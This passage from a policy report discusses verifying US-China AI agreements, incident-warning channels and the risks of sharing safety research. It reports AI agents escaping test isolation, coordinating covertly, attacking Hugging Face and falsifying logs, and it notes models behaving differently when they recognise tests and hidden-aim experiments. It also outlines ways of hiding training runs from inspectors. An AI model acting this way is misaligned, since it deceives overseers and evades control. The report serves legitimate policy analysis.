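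Sensors are therefore better at raising suspicions than at resolving them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that a power meter cannot confirm that the declared calculations ran. To confirm this, the checker needs to re-run some of the calculations or use a mathematical proof that they took place.

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on data connections especially promising. Chips would work in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text answers to users could pass through, but not the huge volume of updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The limit would block some permitted uses, such as making video, and better ways of training over slow connections could defeat it.

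### Sealed devices and people

Engineers could enforce rules on each chip by putting a small secure processor beside it, in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could record the chip's work or restrict which other chips it exchanged data with, and report to inspectors only whether the chip had stayed within the rules.

Both governments would have to trust whoever made the device, because a hidden flaw could let the operator cheat or let a foreign agency spy on the work. A device that can disable a chip also gives whoever controls it power over a country's computing, which is the dependence that China wants to end. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American legislators proposed built-in location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Both governments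 would be more likely to trust devices that they designed together, if each could take apart randomly chosen ones.

Until such technology works, people can do some of the checking. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and close to ready, though they cannot say how well they would work. Pasechnik's defection exposed a programme that satellites and treaty meetings had not. But he escaped to Britain, whereas a Chinese engineer who reported a secret laboratory to an international body would face prosecution for revealing state secrets, as might an American with a security clearance. An agreement would need to protect employees who report violations, and each government would have to accept that some of them would also disclose other secrets.

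The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners to turn off any chips that inspectors could not confirm were doing only permitted work. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off. This may be the most reliable check, and it reveals almost no secrets. It is also the most burdensome for owners, who lose the use of their chips until verification methods improve enough to confirm what the chips are doing.

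Other promises on the present US-China agenda need different checks. If the two governments agree to test models before release, each will want to know that the other released the same model it tested. Scher and Thiergart describe running approved tests in a protected part of a chip, so that neither side sees the other's test questions or model weights, and then comparing a fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model in use. This would show that the approved test was run on the model in use, but not that the test was a good one, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Sensors can't fully verify the Shenzhen understanding either, because they can't detect whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation before approving it.

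### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

A worked example shows how much an inspector could learn. Suppose a government promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations without telling the other. Biden's order used the same figure for its reporting rule, and California's law uses it to define a frontier model. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the number of chips needed is

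10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000.

A site of that size would draw roughly 30 to 40 megawatts, well above the level at which satellites usually detect a data centre. An inspector who counted the chips and read the electricity meter could set an upper limit on the computation done there. Running at full rated speed for ninety days, 32,000 chips could perform at most about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations at the usual numerical precision. The inspector could also tell whether the site's power use followed the pattern typical of training.

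The inspector could not tell from the count and the meter alone whether the chips had trained one large model or ten smaller ones. The inspector also could not learn what data the developer used, what the model could do, or whether it had tried to escape its test environment. To answer these questions, someone would have to examine the records or the model itself, which contain the secrets the host most wants to protect.

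A lower limit requires inspectors to account for a larger share of the chips. Scher and colleagues would ban new training above 10²⁴ operations. The same 32,000 chips could reach that limit in about 22 hours, and 320 of them could reach it in about ninety days. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of the site's computing over those ninety days, the remaining 1 percent would still be enough for a violation. With a limit of 10²⁶, they could leave much more of the computing at a site this size unexplained without missing a violation.

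A developer could also spread the run over ten sites with 3,200 chips each. Each site would use 3 to 4 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably. The sites would have to exchange data over long distances, which slows training, but better methods are reducing the delay. Or the developer could use a single site of 3,200 chips for about two and a half years. At the rate of algorithmic improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, in two years about 3,600 chips could train an equally capable model in ninety days without reaching the limit.

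The hardest training to detect happens after the main run, when developers improve a model by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding its successes. This can add dangerous skills with far less computing than the main run, and much of it looks like ordinary use because the model is mostly producing answers. Scher and colleagues set their limit for further training at 10²³ operations, which the 32,000 chips could perform in a little over two hours. An inspector who approved the original model might therefore know little about the version in use a month later.

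Sacks's claim that the United States cannot verify China's promises is thus too broad. With on-site inspectors, the two countries could probably check a promise about very large training runs within a year or two, while revealing little beyond the number and location of their chips. He is right about small runs, later training and research, because nobody has a reliable way to check these without exposing secrets. Officials who want an agreement soon have reason to start with the largest data centres, but the dangerous work may move elsewhere.

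### What would settle the question

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of these methods have not yet been built or stress-tested. Kimpson and colleagues tested power sensing against attempts to evade it, but they chose the evasion methods themselves. The two governments could learn more from a contest in a rented data centre in a third country, with several thousand chips and no valuable models. One team of American and Chinese engineers would try to hide a training run, and a second would try to detect it using meters, records and sealed devices. A third would act as a dishonest inspector and try to steal the model through the same equipment.

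The governments should agree on the pass mark beforehand. They might require the checkers to catch nine out of ten hidden runs within a week, with no more than one false accusation a year, while the dishonest inspectors learned nothing that helped them copy the model. If the checkers passed when hidden runs used several thousand chips but failed when they used several hundred, the governments would know which limits they could enforce. If the checkers passed only when they saw the code, Cai's objection to audits would be stronger, and negotiators would have to choose between weaker checks and less secrecy.

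To test whether they would let inspectors into their own countries, which a contest would not show, each government could invite the other to count the chips in one commercial data centre under managed access, with the screens off and the cabinets closed. Scher and Thiergart think such counts could begin in less than a year, and the inspectors would learn little about any model. If a government refused even this, its reasons would be more about sovereignty or mistrust than the limits of the technology.

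## Will a government warn its rival in time?

An AI accident can cross a border in minutes, whereas an inspector may need weeks to count a country's chips. The government of the country where an accident starts is often the best placed to warn others. The main practical result of the talks so far is the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September, which relies on each government to warn its rival.

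Governments have accepted duties to warn each other about reactor accidents and epidemics, and the United States and China have had an emergency telephone line since 1998. The record of these arrangements suggests that warnings fail more often because officials do not want to admit an accident, or because the other side will not take the call, than because there is no line.

### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

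A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials evacuated the nearest town the following afternoon but told no foreign government. On the morning of 28 April, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, set off a radiation alarm, and Swedish engineers first looked for a leak at their own plant. Soviet television announced the accident in a few sentences at nine that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion. Polish officials began giving children iodine the next day. Iodine protects the thyroid best if people take it before or within hours of exposure, so a warning on the first day would have made the treatment more effective.

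Government experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in less than a month in the summer of 1986. The United States, the Soviet Union and China signed it on 26 September, and it took effect a month later. Article 1 covers accidents at listed types of facilities that release radioactive material, or probably will, if the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government responsible must tell the countries at risk "forthwith" what happened, when and where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must then give them whatever information they need to limit the harm. Each member names a contact point that can receive a warning at any hour.

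The convention sets no threshold for significant radiation, so the government that has the accident decides whether it must warn anyone. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. French experts traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals, and Russia's weather service confirmed unusually high levels near Mayak, a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia's state nuclear company denied that there had been an accident, and Moscow issued no notification. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so even if the plant was the source, Moscow could have argued that it was not required to warn them.

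The convention does not require governments to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Its list includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which covers a submarine's reactor but not its missiles. Article 3 allows governments to report other accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, declared that they would report those involving weapons. A similar exemption for AI would leave a larger gap, because an army may use the same model as a bank, whereas a warhead is a different machine from a reactor.

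### The health regulations and Wuhan

The International Health Regulations, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, reduce this discretion. China had concealed the spread of the respiratory disease SARS in the winter of 2002–03, when governments had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. A health ministry must now ask four questions about any unexplained outbreak:

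- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It must report a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, whatever the answers. The WHO may also act on news reports, doctors' messages or information from another government. It must ask the country concerned for confirmation, and that country must give an initial reply within 24 hours. If the country refuses the WHO's help, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments when the danger justifies it.

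These other sources mattered in Wuhan. On 30 December 2019 the city's health authorities sent hospitals urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia, and the notices leaked online. The next day the authorities posted a statement about 27 cases on their website, where the WHO's office in China found it. The WHO asked Beijing for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January, when there were 44 known patients. The news travelled quickly by the standard of Chernobyl, though the Chinese government had not sent it to the WHO.

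China took longer to share the information that other countries needed most. Chinese laboratories had decoded the genome of the COVID-19 virus by 3 January 2020, the day the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish findings without permission. Zhang Yongzhen, a scientist in Shanghai, released a genome through an Australian colleague on 11 January, and the government shared its own the next day. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Wuhan's mayor later said that as a local official he could disclose such information only after he was authorised to. A Chinese AI laboratory, or the city officials responsible for it, might wait for permission in the same way while an escaped model spread.

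The investigation after the outbreak threatened Beijing more than the first warning had. An international team visited Wuhan in early 2021, and that July the WHO proposed a second study that would include audits of the city's laboratories. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, rejected the plan as showing "arrogance toward science". Chinese officials called the inquiry political and asked the WHO to examine an American army laboratory too. A government has a reason to delay a warning if it expects an audit to follow. The two governments might therefore warn each other sooner through the AI channel if they agreed that a warning gave the other side no right to inspect, although they would then learn less about what caused an incident.

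### Calls that went unanswered

In spring 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed at a Chinese base without permission. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and kept the aircraft and its secret equipment for three months. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of proposals, records that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the collision, as they had after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

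The two countries added a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, but calls on it require 48 hours' notice. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart to explain the action. Beijing declined, and said a few days later that Washington had not created "the proper atmosphere". China evidently thought that taking the call would look like accepting the shootdown.

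Chinese officials have reportedly compared crisis lines to a seat belt for a speeding driver. The argument is that a dependable line would encourage American forces to take more risks close to China. It has some force for patrols, which mostly take place near China's coast rather than America's. It is weaker for AI, because both countries run risky experiments at home and either could need a warning from the other.

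Beijing has also cut off regular talks to express displeasure. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled or suspended eight forms of contact, including talks on climate change, drugs and maritime safety. The climate talks resumed that November, but the maritime safety talks did not meet again until April 2024. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend the maritime talks as a model for AI because the two governments have sustained them through regular meetings on a narrow subject. The talks have lasted since 1998, but they went more than two years without a meeting, and the two countries' ships and aircraft had many close encounters in that time.

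Governments in a dispute may keep sending simple notices even after they stop holding talks. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan. Two months later it launched a long-range missile into the Pacific and, according to the Pentagon, told Washington beforehand. The notice required no meeting and conceded nothing about Taiwan, and it protected China from a dangerous misunderstanding. One launch is limited evidence, but it suggests that AI warnings should be short messages between officials on duty, so that neither president has to decide whether to take a call.

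The September summit may also improve the military lines. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* says those lines alone would not be enough for AI, because their staff lack the expertise to judge how serious an AI incident is and there are no agreed definitions to work from.

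### The crash of flight MU5735

Civil aviation shows that the two countries can investigate an accident together without telling the public much. On 21 March 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737-800, flight MU5735, fell from cruising altitude into a hillside in Guangxi, in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, and the country that designed or built it has a right to take part. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) therefore sent investigators to China, with advisers from Boeing, and helped Chinese officials recover the cockpit recording at its laboratory in Washington.

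American and Chinese investigators could cooperate because thousands of similar aircraft were in use worldwide, so a fault in the Boeing would have put passengers in both countries in danger. In May 2022 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the board would issue urgent recommendations if it had any safety concerns. It issued none, so airlines could be somewhat reassured.

The rules call for a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise for a public statement on each anniversary. China's aviation regulator published brief updates in 2023 and 2024 that identified no fault in the aircraft. In reply to a 2025 information request, it refused to release its findings, saying that publication could endanger national security and social stability. It has still not published a final report. Most of what the public knows about the flight data came from the American side. *The Wall Street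 Journal* reported in May 2022 that, according to American officials' preliminary assessment, someone in the cockpit had put the aircraft into its dive.

An AI channel could likewise carry useful information that neither government publishes. For instance, engineers in both countries could learn that a widely used tool for running agents had failed, without learning the developer's name. But the NTSB had a right to take part that did not depend on the state of relations at the time, and its own experts knew the aircraft. Neither government has given the other such a right for AI. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the two governments are cooperating usefully or not at all.

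### What is known of the AI channel

Washington proposed the channel only for incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty, so a government that stayed silent would not break any law. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip export controls were not up for discussion.

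Mint reports that Bessent worked on the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade. Neither man's office is an obvious place to receive an urgent overnight warning about a runaway program. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety bodies or new regulatory agencies. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks who will staff each end of the channel, and whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

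The presidents were due to settle the details in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), an AFP report carried by Khaleej Times. Neither government has said that they did. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump did not explain what his "joint guardrails" would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

Experts have suggested several triggers for a warning. Triolo proposes that governments report any agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Triolo's trigger would produce far more warnings than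 Chan's, including some about harmless events, but officials could send them before anyone was hurt.

A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of. Triolo argues that each country first needs a domestic rule requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Prokerala's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) describes a plan by Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, to pair domestic reporting with a secure line to Beijing. Reports of serious failures would be part of enforceable federal standards, and the line would be modelled on the one that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Without the domestic requirement, a company's lawyers could in effect decide whether the American government learned of an incident it could report to Beijing.

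Chinese companies may be even less willing to report. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", because they already struggle to win trust abroad. In October outside researchers said they had detected a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" by some agents but found no deliberate targeting or coordination, and said the activity came from tests of other companies' models. The incident appears to have been minor, and it became public because outsiders noticed it.

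### If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese server

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of hacking skill. According to an investigation by METR, an American research group that evaluates frontier models, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. According to VOA, they also falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

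Suppose that on 12 July some of these agents had also entered a server in Hangzhou where a Chinese cloud company kept copies of open models. Such an intrusion is plausible. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

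Under a rule copied from the 1986 convention, the duty to warn would fall on the United States, because the agents belonged to a company under its jurisdiction. They had left their test environment and crossed a border, which meets most of the conditions for a warning. Washington would still have to decide whether the break-in "could be" significant for safety in China. An official who wanted to stay silent could point out that the server held only public models and that nobody had suffered much damage.

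Washington would have to warn Beijing at once, but it could hardly have done so before OpenAI identified the agents on 20 July, eight days after the break-in in Hangzhou. The warning might have taken longer, because no general federal rule required OpenAI to report the incident. California, if its law applied, would have given OpenAI 15 days, until 4 August, to report to the state. That law covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, but a separate clause on models that deceive their developers might have applied because the agents falsified logs.

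The health test would give a clearer answer. The damage was probably not serious, but an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents was certainly unusual, and it had already reached two countries. The last two points are enough to meet the test, whether or not Washington or Beijing also expected other countries to block OpenAI's services.

The health regulations also make each government report events on its own territory, even when it does not know the cause. In this example China would probably have had to report first. If the cloud company noticed the intrusion on 12 July and treated it as serious, it would have had four hours to tell the Chinese authorities. They could have assessed it that day and would then have had to notify Washington by 13 July. If US officials assessed the attack on Hugging Face on the day the company disclosed it, the US would have had to report it by 17 July.

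| | Rule based on the 1986 convention | Rule based on the health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Who warns whom | Washington warns Beijing | Each warns the other about the break-in on its own territory |
| Does the case qualify? | Only if Washington thinks it could affect safety in China | Yes, because it is unusual and has crossed a border |
| Likely date | 20 July or later | China by 13 July, the US by 17 July |
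| Main secrets at risk | OpenAI's hacking tests, and the software flaws its agents used | The Chinese server's contents and defences, and the flaws in Hugging Face's systems |

An early Chinese message could also have helped the Americans find the culprit. Under the health rules, a government must reply to a request for confirmation within a day. Washington would then have had reason to ask the leading laboratories whether any of their agents were running out of control, and OpenAI might have checked its own before 20 July. The dates in the table are the best case, however, because the 24 hours begin only when officials finish their assessment, and a ministry that wanted more time could prolong it.

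Each warning would reveal information its sender might prefer to keep secret. An American warning would reveal to Beijing that OpenAI was testing agents for hacking, that they could break into a well-known company, and that the barriers around them had failed. If the warning described the software flaw the agents had used, Chinese intelligence could try it on other American systems before engineers fixed it. A Chinese warning would reveal to American intelligence how quickly the company had noticed the intruders, and perhaps what else was on the server. If the server used chips smuggled past American export controls, its owner would have a strong reason to tell nobody, including Beijing.

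The first message could leave most of this out. The Chinese defenders would need to know when the break-in happened, which network addresses the agents were using, whether the agents were still active, and how to block them. They would not need the model's weights, the test questions or details of how the agents had coordinated. Details of the flaw could go to the software's maker, as happened when Calif reported the weakness in WeChat.

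Beijing would also have to believe the message. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government could convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. To a Chinese investigator, an American program that breaks into a server and falsifies logs looks much like espionage, and a spy agency would also call it an accident. Beijing would be more likely to believe a message that arrived before it had noticed the intrusion, because spies rarely disclose their own operations. Chinese engineers could compare the addresses and times in the message with their own records. Since the agents had falsified some logs, the first American message might contain mistakes, and Washington would have to correct them as it learned more.

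The proposed triggers for the AI channel would lead to different results in this case. Triolo's would require a warning, and Chan's probably would not, since no hospital lost power and the economic damage was small. Bessent's would leave each government to decide whether the break-in was a national security event. The health test is the best starting point because it would apply to a strange event before it did serious damage. It would also apply to many trivial events, perhaps including the one involving the Tencent agents if the map app's servers were abroad, so the two governments would need a very short form for minor reports.

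### How outsiders could tell whether the channel works

The earliest evidence of a working warning channel would be a published definition of an incident, in the same terms in English and Chinese, and the name of the office that receives warnings in each country. The governments could publish both without revealing secrets. Laws requiring AI companies to report such incidents to those offices within hours would show that the governments expected to have warnings to send. If a year passes and the only public description is still the sentence from September, the governments have probably done little to put the channel into practice.

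Drills would also be easy to see. Operators in Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour, and the IAEA regularly runs exercises in which governments report an imaginary nuclear accident. The United States and China could announce a joint exercise without disclosing the scenario. A drill during a dispute would be more informative than one during a friendly summit. The trade truce runs out in about January 2027. If the two sides kept testing the line while they imposed new tariffs or chip controls, they would have kept a channel open through a dispute, which did not happen with the maritime talks in 2022.

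The best evidence would come from incidents that become public through other sources, such as the victim, a journalist or a company's own report. Reporters could then ask both governments whether and when one had warned the other through the channel. If the warning came before the public disclosure, and the receiving government confirmed it, the channel would have worked. The governments could also publish the number of warnings sent each year, without their contents. A total of zero would be good news in a year without known incidents, but after a year like 2026 it would mean that officials had not used the channel when they needed it.

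## Does sharing safety knowledge strengthen the rival?

A government that warns its rival about an accident reveals a little about its own systems. Helping the rival prevent accidents would usually reveal more, because engineers would have to explain how to test, control or repair a model. Opponents fear that such help would make the rival stronger as well as safer.

Knowledge that makes a system safer can also make it more capable. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers partly to stop them from giving harmful ones, and the same training makes the models much more useful. Sharing knowledge can also expose weaknesses, since a rival that sees which attacks a laboratory tests for can guess which ones it has overlooked. Finally, an owner may be more willing to use a safer system. For example, a general who distrusts an autonomous drone will not deploy it until engineers make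 it reliable.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced this choice over permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. It began fitting them in the early 1960s, first to weapons stationed in Europe, so that neither a rogue officer nor a host government could use the weapons without the president's authority. The first locks were fairly simple switches that interrupted the arming circuit. Later ones are electronic, sit deep inside the weapon and can disable it after several wrong codes.

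The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech at the University of Michigan. Soviet engineers could use the idea to build their own locks.

In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen and brought back a request for help with the locks. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help, according to Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and favours cooperation. The department's legal argument looks weak,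 because the treaty bans assistance to stop more countries from becoming nuclear powers, and it counts China as an existing one. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought that China might have received help with the locks from Russia instead.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes such differences to the complexity of the technology. An American official could explain an early lock without describing the warhead. A modern lock is part of the weapon's design, so helping another country install one requires long contact between specialists and practical knowledge that is hard to write down. Ding argues that governments can share simple safety technology even with an enemy, but that sharing complex technology requires scientists on both sides who already trust each other.

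This fits the help the United States gave Russia with nuclear security in the 1990s, when scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked closely together. But at the time, Washington also feared the collapse of Russian controls more than it feared Russia itself. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from the effect of politics.

Safety can also make a weapon easier to use, as Chinese warheads show. Hecker and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that China relied on careful handling instead of safe design. Its warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", meaning that an accidental explosion at any single point in the conventional explosive will not set off a significant nuclear blast. A country with such warheads has good reason to store them away from its missiles. If it made them safer, it could keep them mounted and ready to launch, which would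 leave its leaders less time to discover that an alarm was false.

### The laboratory exchange and the Cox Report

In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. He wanted the laboratories to begin with basic science and the protection of nuclear materials, and later to discuss the safety of the weapons. His hosts had shown particular interest in weapon safety. The State Department approved a narrower programme on nonproliferation and safeguards, which are methods of tracking nuclear material to keep it from being diverted to weapons. Officials from six departments and agencies oversaw the programme.

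Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. They covered the protection of nuclear materials, ways of verifying arms agreements, monitoring equipment, export controls, and energy and the environment. The largest event was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute in Beijing. Engineers showed Chinese officials how to combine separate devices into one system for guarding nuclear material. Hecker had found security at the institute "lax or non-existent" four years earlier.

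The exchange between laboratories collapsed in 1999, in the uproar over a congressional report that accused China of stealing design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. The House committee behind the report, chaired by the California Republican Christopher Cox, had started work in June 1998 on American technology that China might have gained by launching American satellites. It added suspected espionage at the weapons laboratories that October, according to *The Cox Committee Report* from the Center for International Security and Cooperation. The committee released the public version of its own report on 25 May 1999.

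Much of the committee's evidence came from a Chinese informant who approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995. The informant's material described seven American warheads, including the W-88, which is used on submarine missiles. The document on the W-88 was dated 1988. Washington approved the exchange six years later, so the exchange cannot have been the document's source, although earlier visits by scientists might have been.

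American intelligence agencies were more cautious than the Cox committee. In April 1999 they judged that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But they could not say how much China owed to spying and how much to conversations with foreign scientists, published material or its own research. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had long worked with Chinese colleagues, objected in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the Cox committee alleged large losses without weighing them against the benefits of cooperation.

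No court has convicted anyone of giving China the W-88 information. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, and prosecutors persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. *The New York Times*, which had first reported the alleged theft, later acknowledged failings in its coverage.

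The committee's original subject better shows how safety advice can strengthen a rival. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in 1996, engineers from Loral, the satellite's maker, helped review the cause. Investigators later claimed that American advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable, and the same improvements can help a missile. Loral paid a $14 million fine, and Hughes, another satellite company, paid $32 million over similar charges. Lewis Franklin, a missile expert at Stanford, replied that the more reliable rockets mostly launched American-built satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The China Spy Scandal That Never Was*. Both claims could be true, since the United States gained customers in Asia and China gained a better rocket.

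### What the science agreement leaves out

Civilian cooperation survived the Cox Report. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre outside Beijing for training in nuclear security. Rivalry has since derailed the official work, but experts from both countries met there again in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped arrange the meeting.

The US and Chinese governments cooperate on science under a general agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in January 1979. After several short extensions it lapsed in August 2024, and the governments renewed it that December for five years. The new version covers only basic research and excludes what Washington calls critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI, advanced semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology. It also has stricter terms on intellectual property, data sharing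 and researcher safety.

The agreement governs work between government agencies, so an American professor may still write a paper on AI safety with a Chinese one. But if the two governments wanted their own testers to study a model together, they would need new terms on who owns the results and who can see the data. Such terms may now be most useful in AI, which is one of the fields Washington was least willing to include.

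### Which AI topics carry the least risk

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to sort AI safety research by how dangerous it is to share. It assesses each subject for four risks: cooperation could advance the world's most capable AI, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

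They then apply the questions to four kinds of work. Verification means ways of proving a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing went into it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, infrastructure is shared computers and software for research, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The table gives the ratings for each kind.

| Kind of work | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
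|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Sharing protocols is relatively safe because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification confirms facts that the owner has chosen to declare, though inspectors may see too much and a partner may rig the devices used for checking. Publishing the devices' designs and paying outsiders to find flaws would make rigging harder. Shared computers are riskier because people can use them for almost anything.

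Evaluations are harder to share because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many problems, and developers then built the method into their products. A tester who shares such a technique also helps the rival improve its model.

These ratings are based on researchers' judgement rather than experiments, and many of the researchers work on AI safety and want more cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues also assess only risks, so a low rating does not show that cooperation on that subject is worthwhile. They mention that safety work can make a system more suitable for use, but they do not treat the owner's greater readiness to use it as a separate danger, an omission that matters most for military AI.

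### Three cases

Suppose American scientists have written 300 questions that measure whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The questions would not make ordinary models much better, but together they would show which steps experts consider hardest. A developer who wanted a dangerous model could also use its score to measure progress. Bucknall and colleagues single out tests on biological and other weapons as a way specialist knowledge could leak.

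The scientists could still share much of the method. They could describe how to compare beginners who use a model with beginners who use only the internet on a harmless laboratory task, and how large a difference should worry a government. Each country would write its own questions. Engineers could use a sealed computer, like those proposed for verifying AI agreements, to run one country's test on the other's model without exposing either. Early trials suggest that this is possible, though neither government has reason yet to trust such a computer with its most sensitive questions.

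**A method for finding hidden aims.** A model may behave well in tests while pursuing an aim that its developers did not intend. In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four other teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

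Bucknall and colleagues do not assess this kind of research, but by their criteria most of it looks fairly safe to share. Scientists can develop the method on open models that both countries already have, without revealing secrets about their best ones, and it does little to make a model more capable. Like a permissive action link, it is meant to stop a powerful machine from acting without its owner's authority. It also has the same drawback, because a Chinese or American commander who trusted the method would be more willing to put an AI agent in charge of something important. If the method sometimes missed a hidden aim, that trust would be dangerous to both countries.

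Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology applies here too. A published paper may convey the general idea, but using it well on a particular frontier model might require engineers to discuss how that model was built. Few American companies would allow that even with each other.

Suppose an American laboratory's model finds a flaw in software that banks in both countries use. A report of the flaw would reveal almost nothing about how to build better AI, so it would raise little concern under the first two of Bucknall and colleagues' questions. The danger is that attackers could also use the details in the weeks before engineers repair the software. China requires software makers to report flaws to the government within two days, so an American who told a Chinese software maker would in effect be telling the Chinese government.

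Before the flaw is repaired, the sender could limit its warning to telling the rival's banks which service to disconnect. After the repair, there is little left to protect except how the laboratory found the flaw. A flaw in an open AI model is harder to handle because nobody can repair every downloaded copy. If a report revealed a phrase that makes the model ignore its safeguards, criminals could keep using the phrase long after the developer had fixed the original.

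### Collection and political cover

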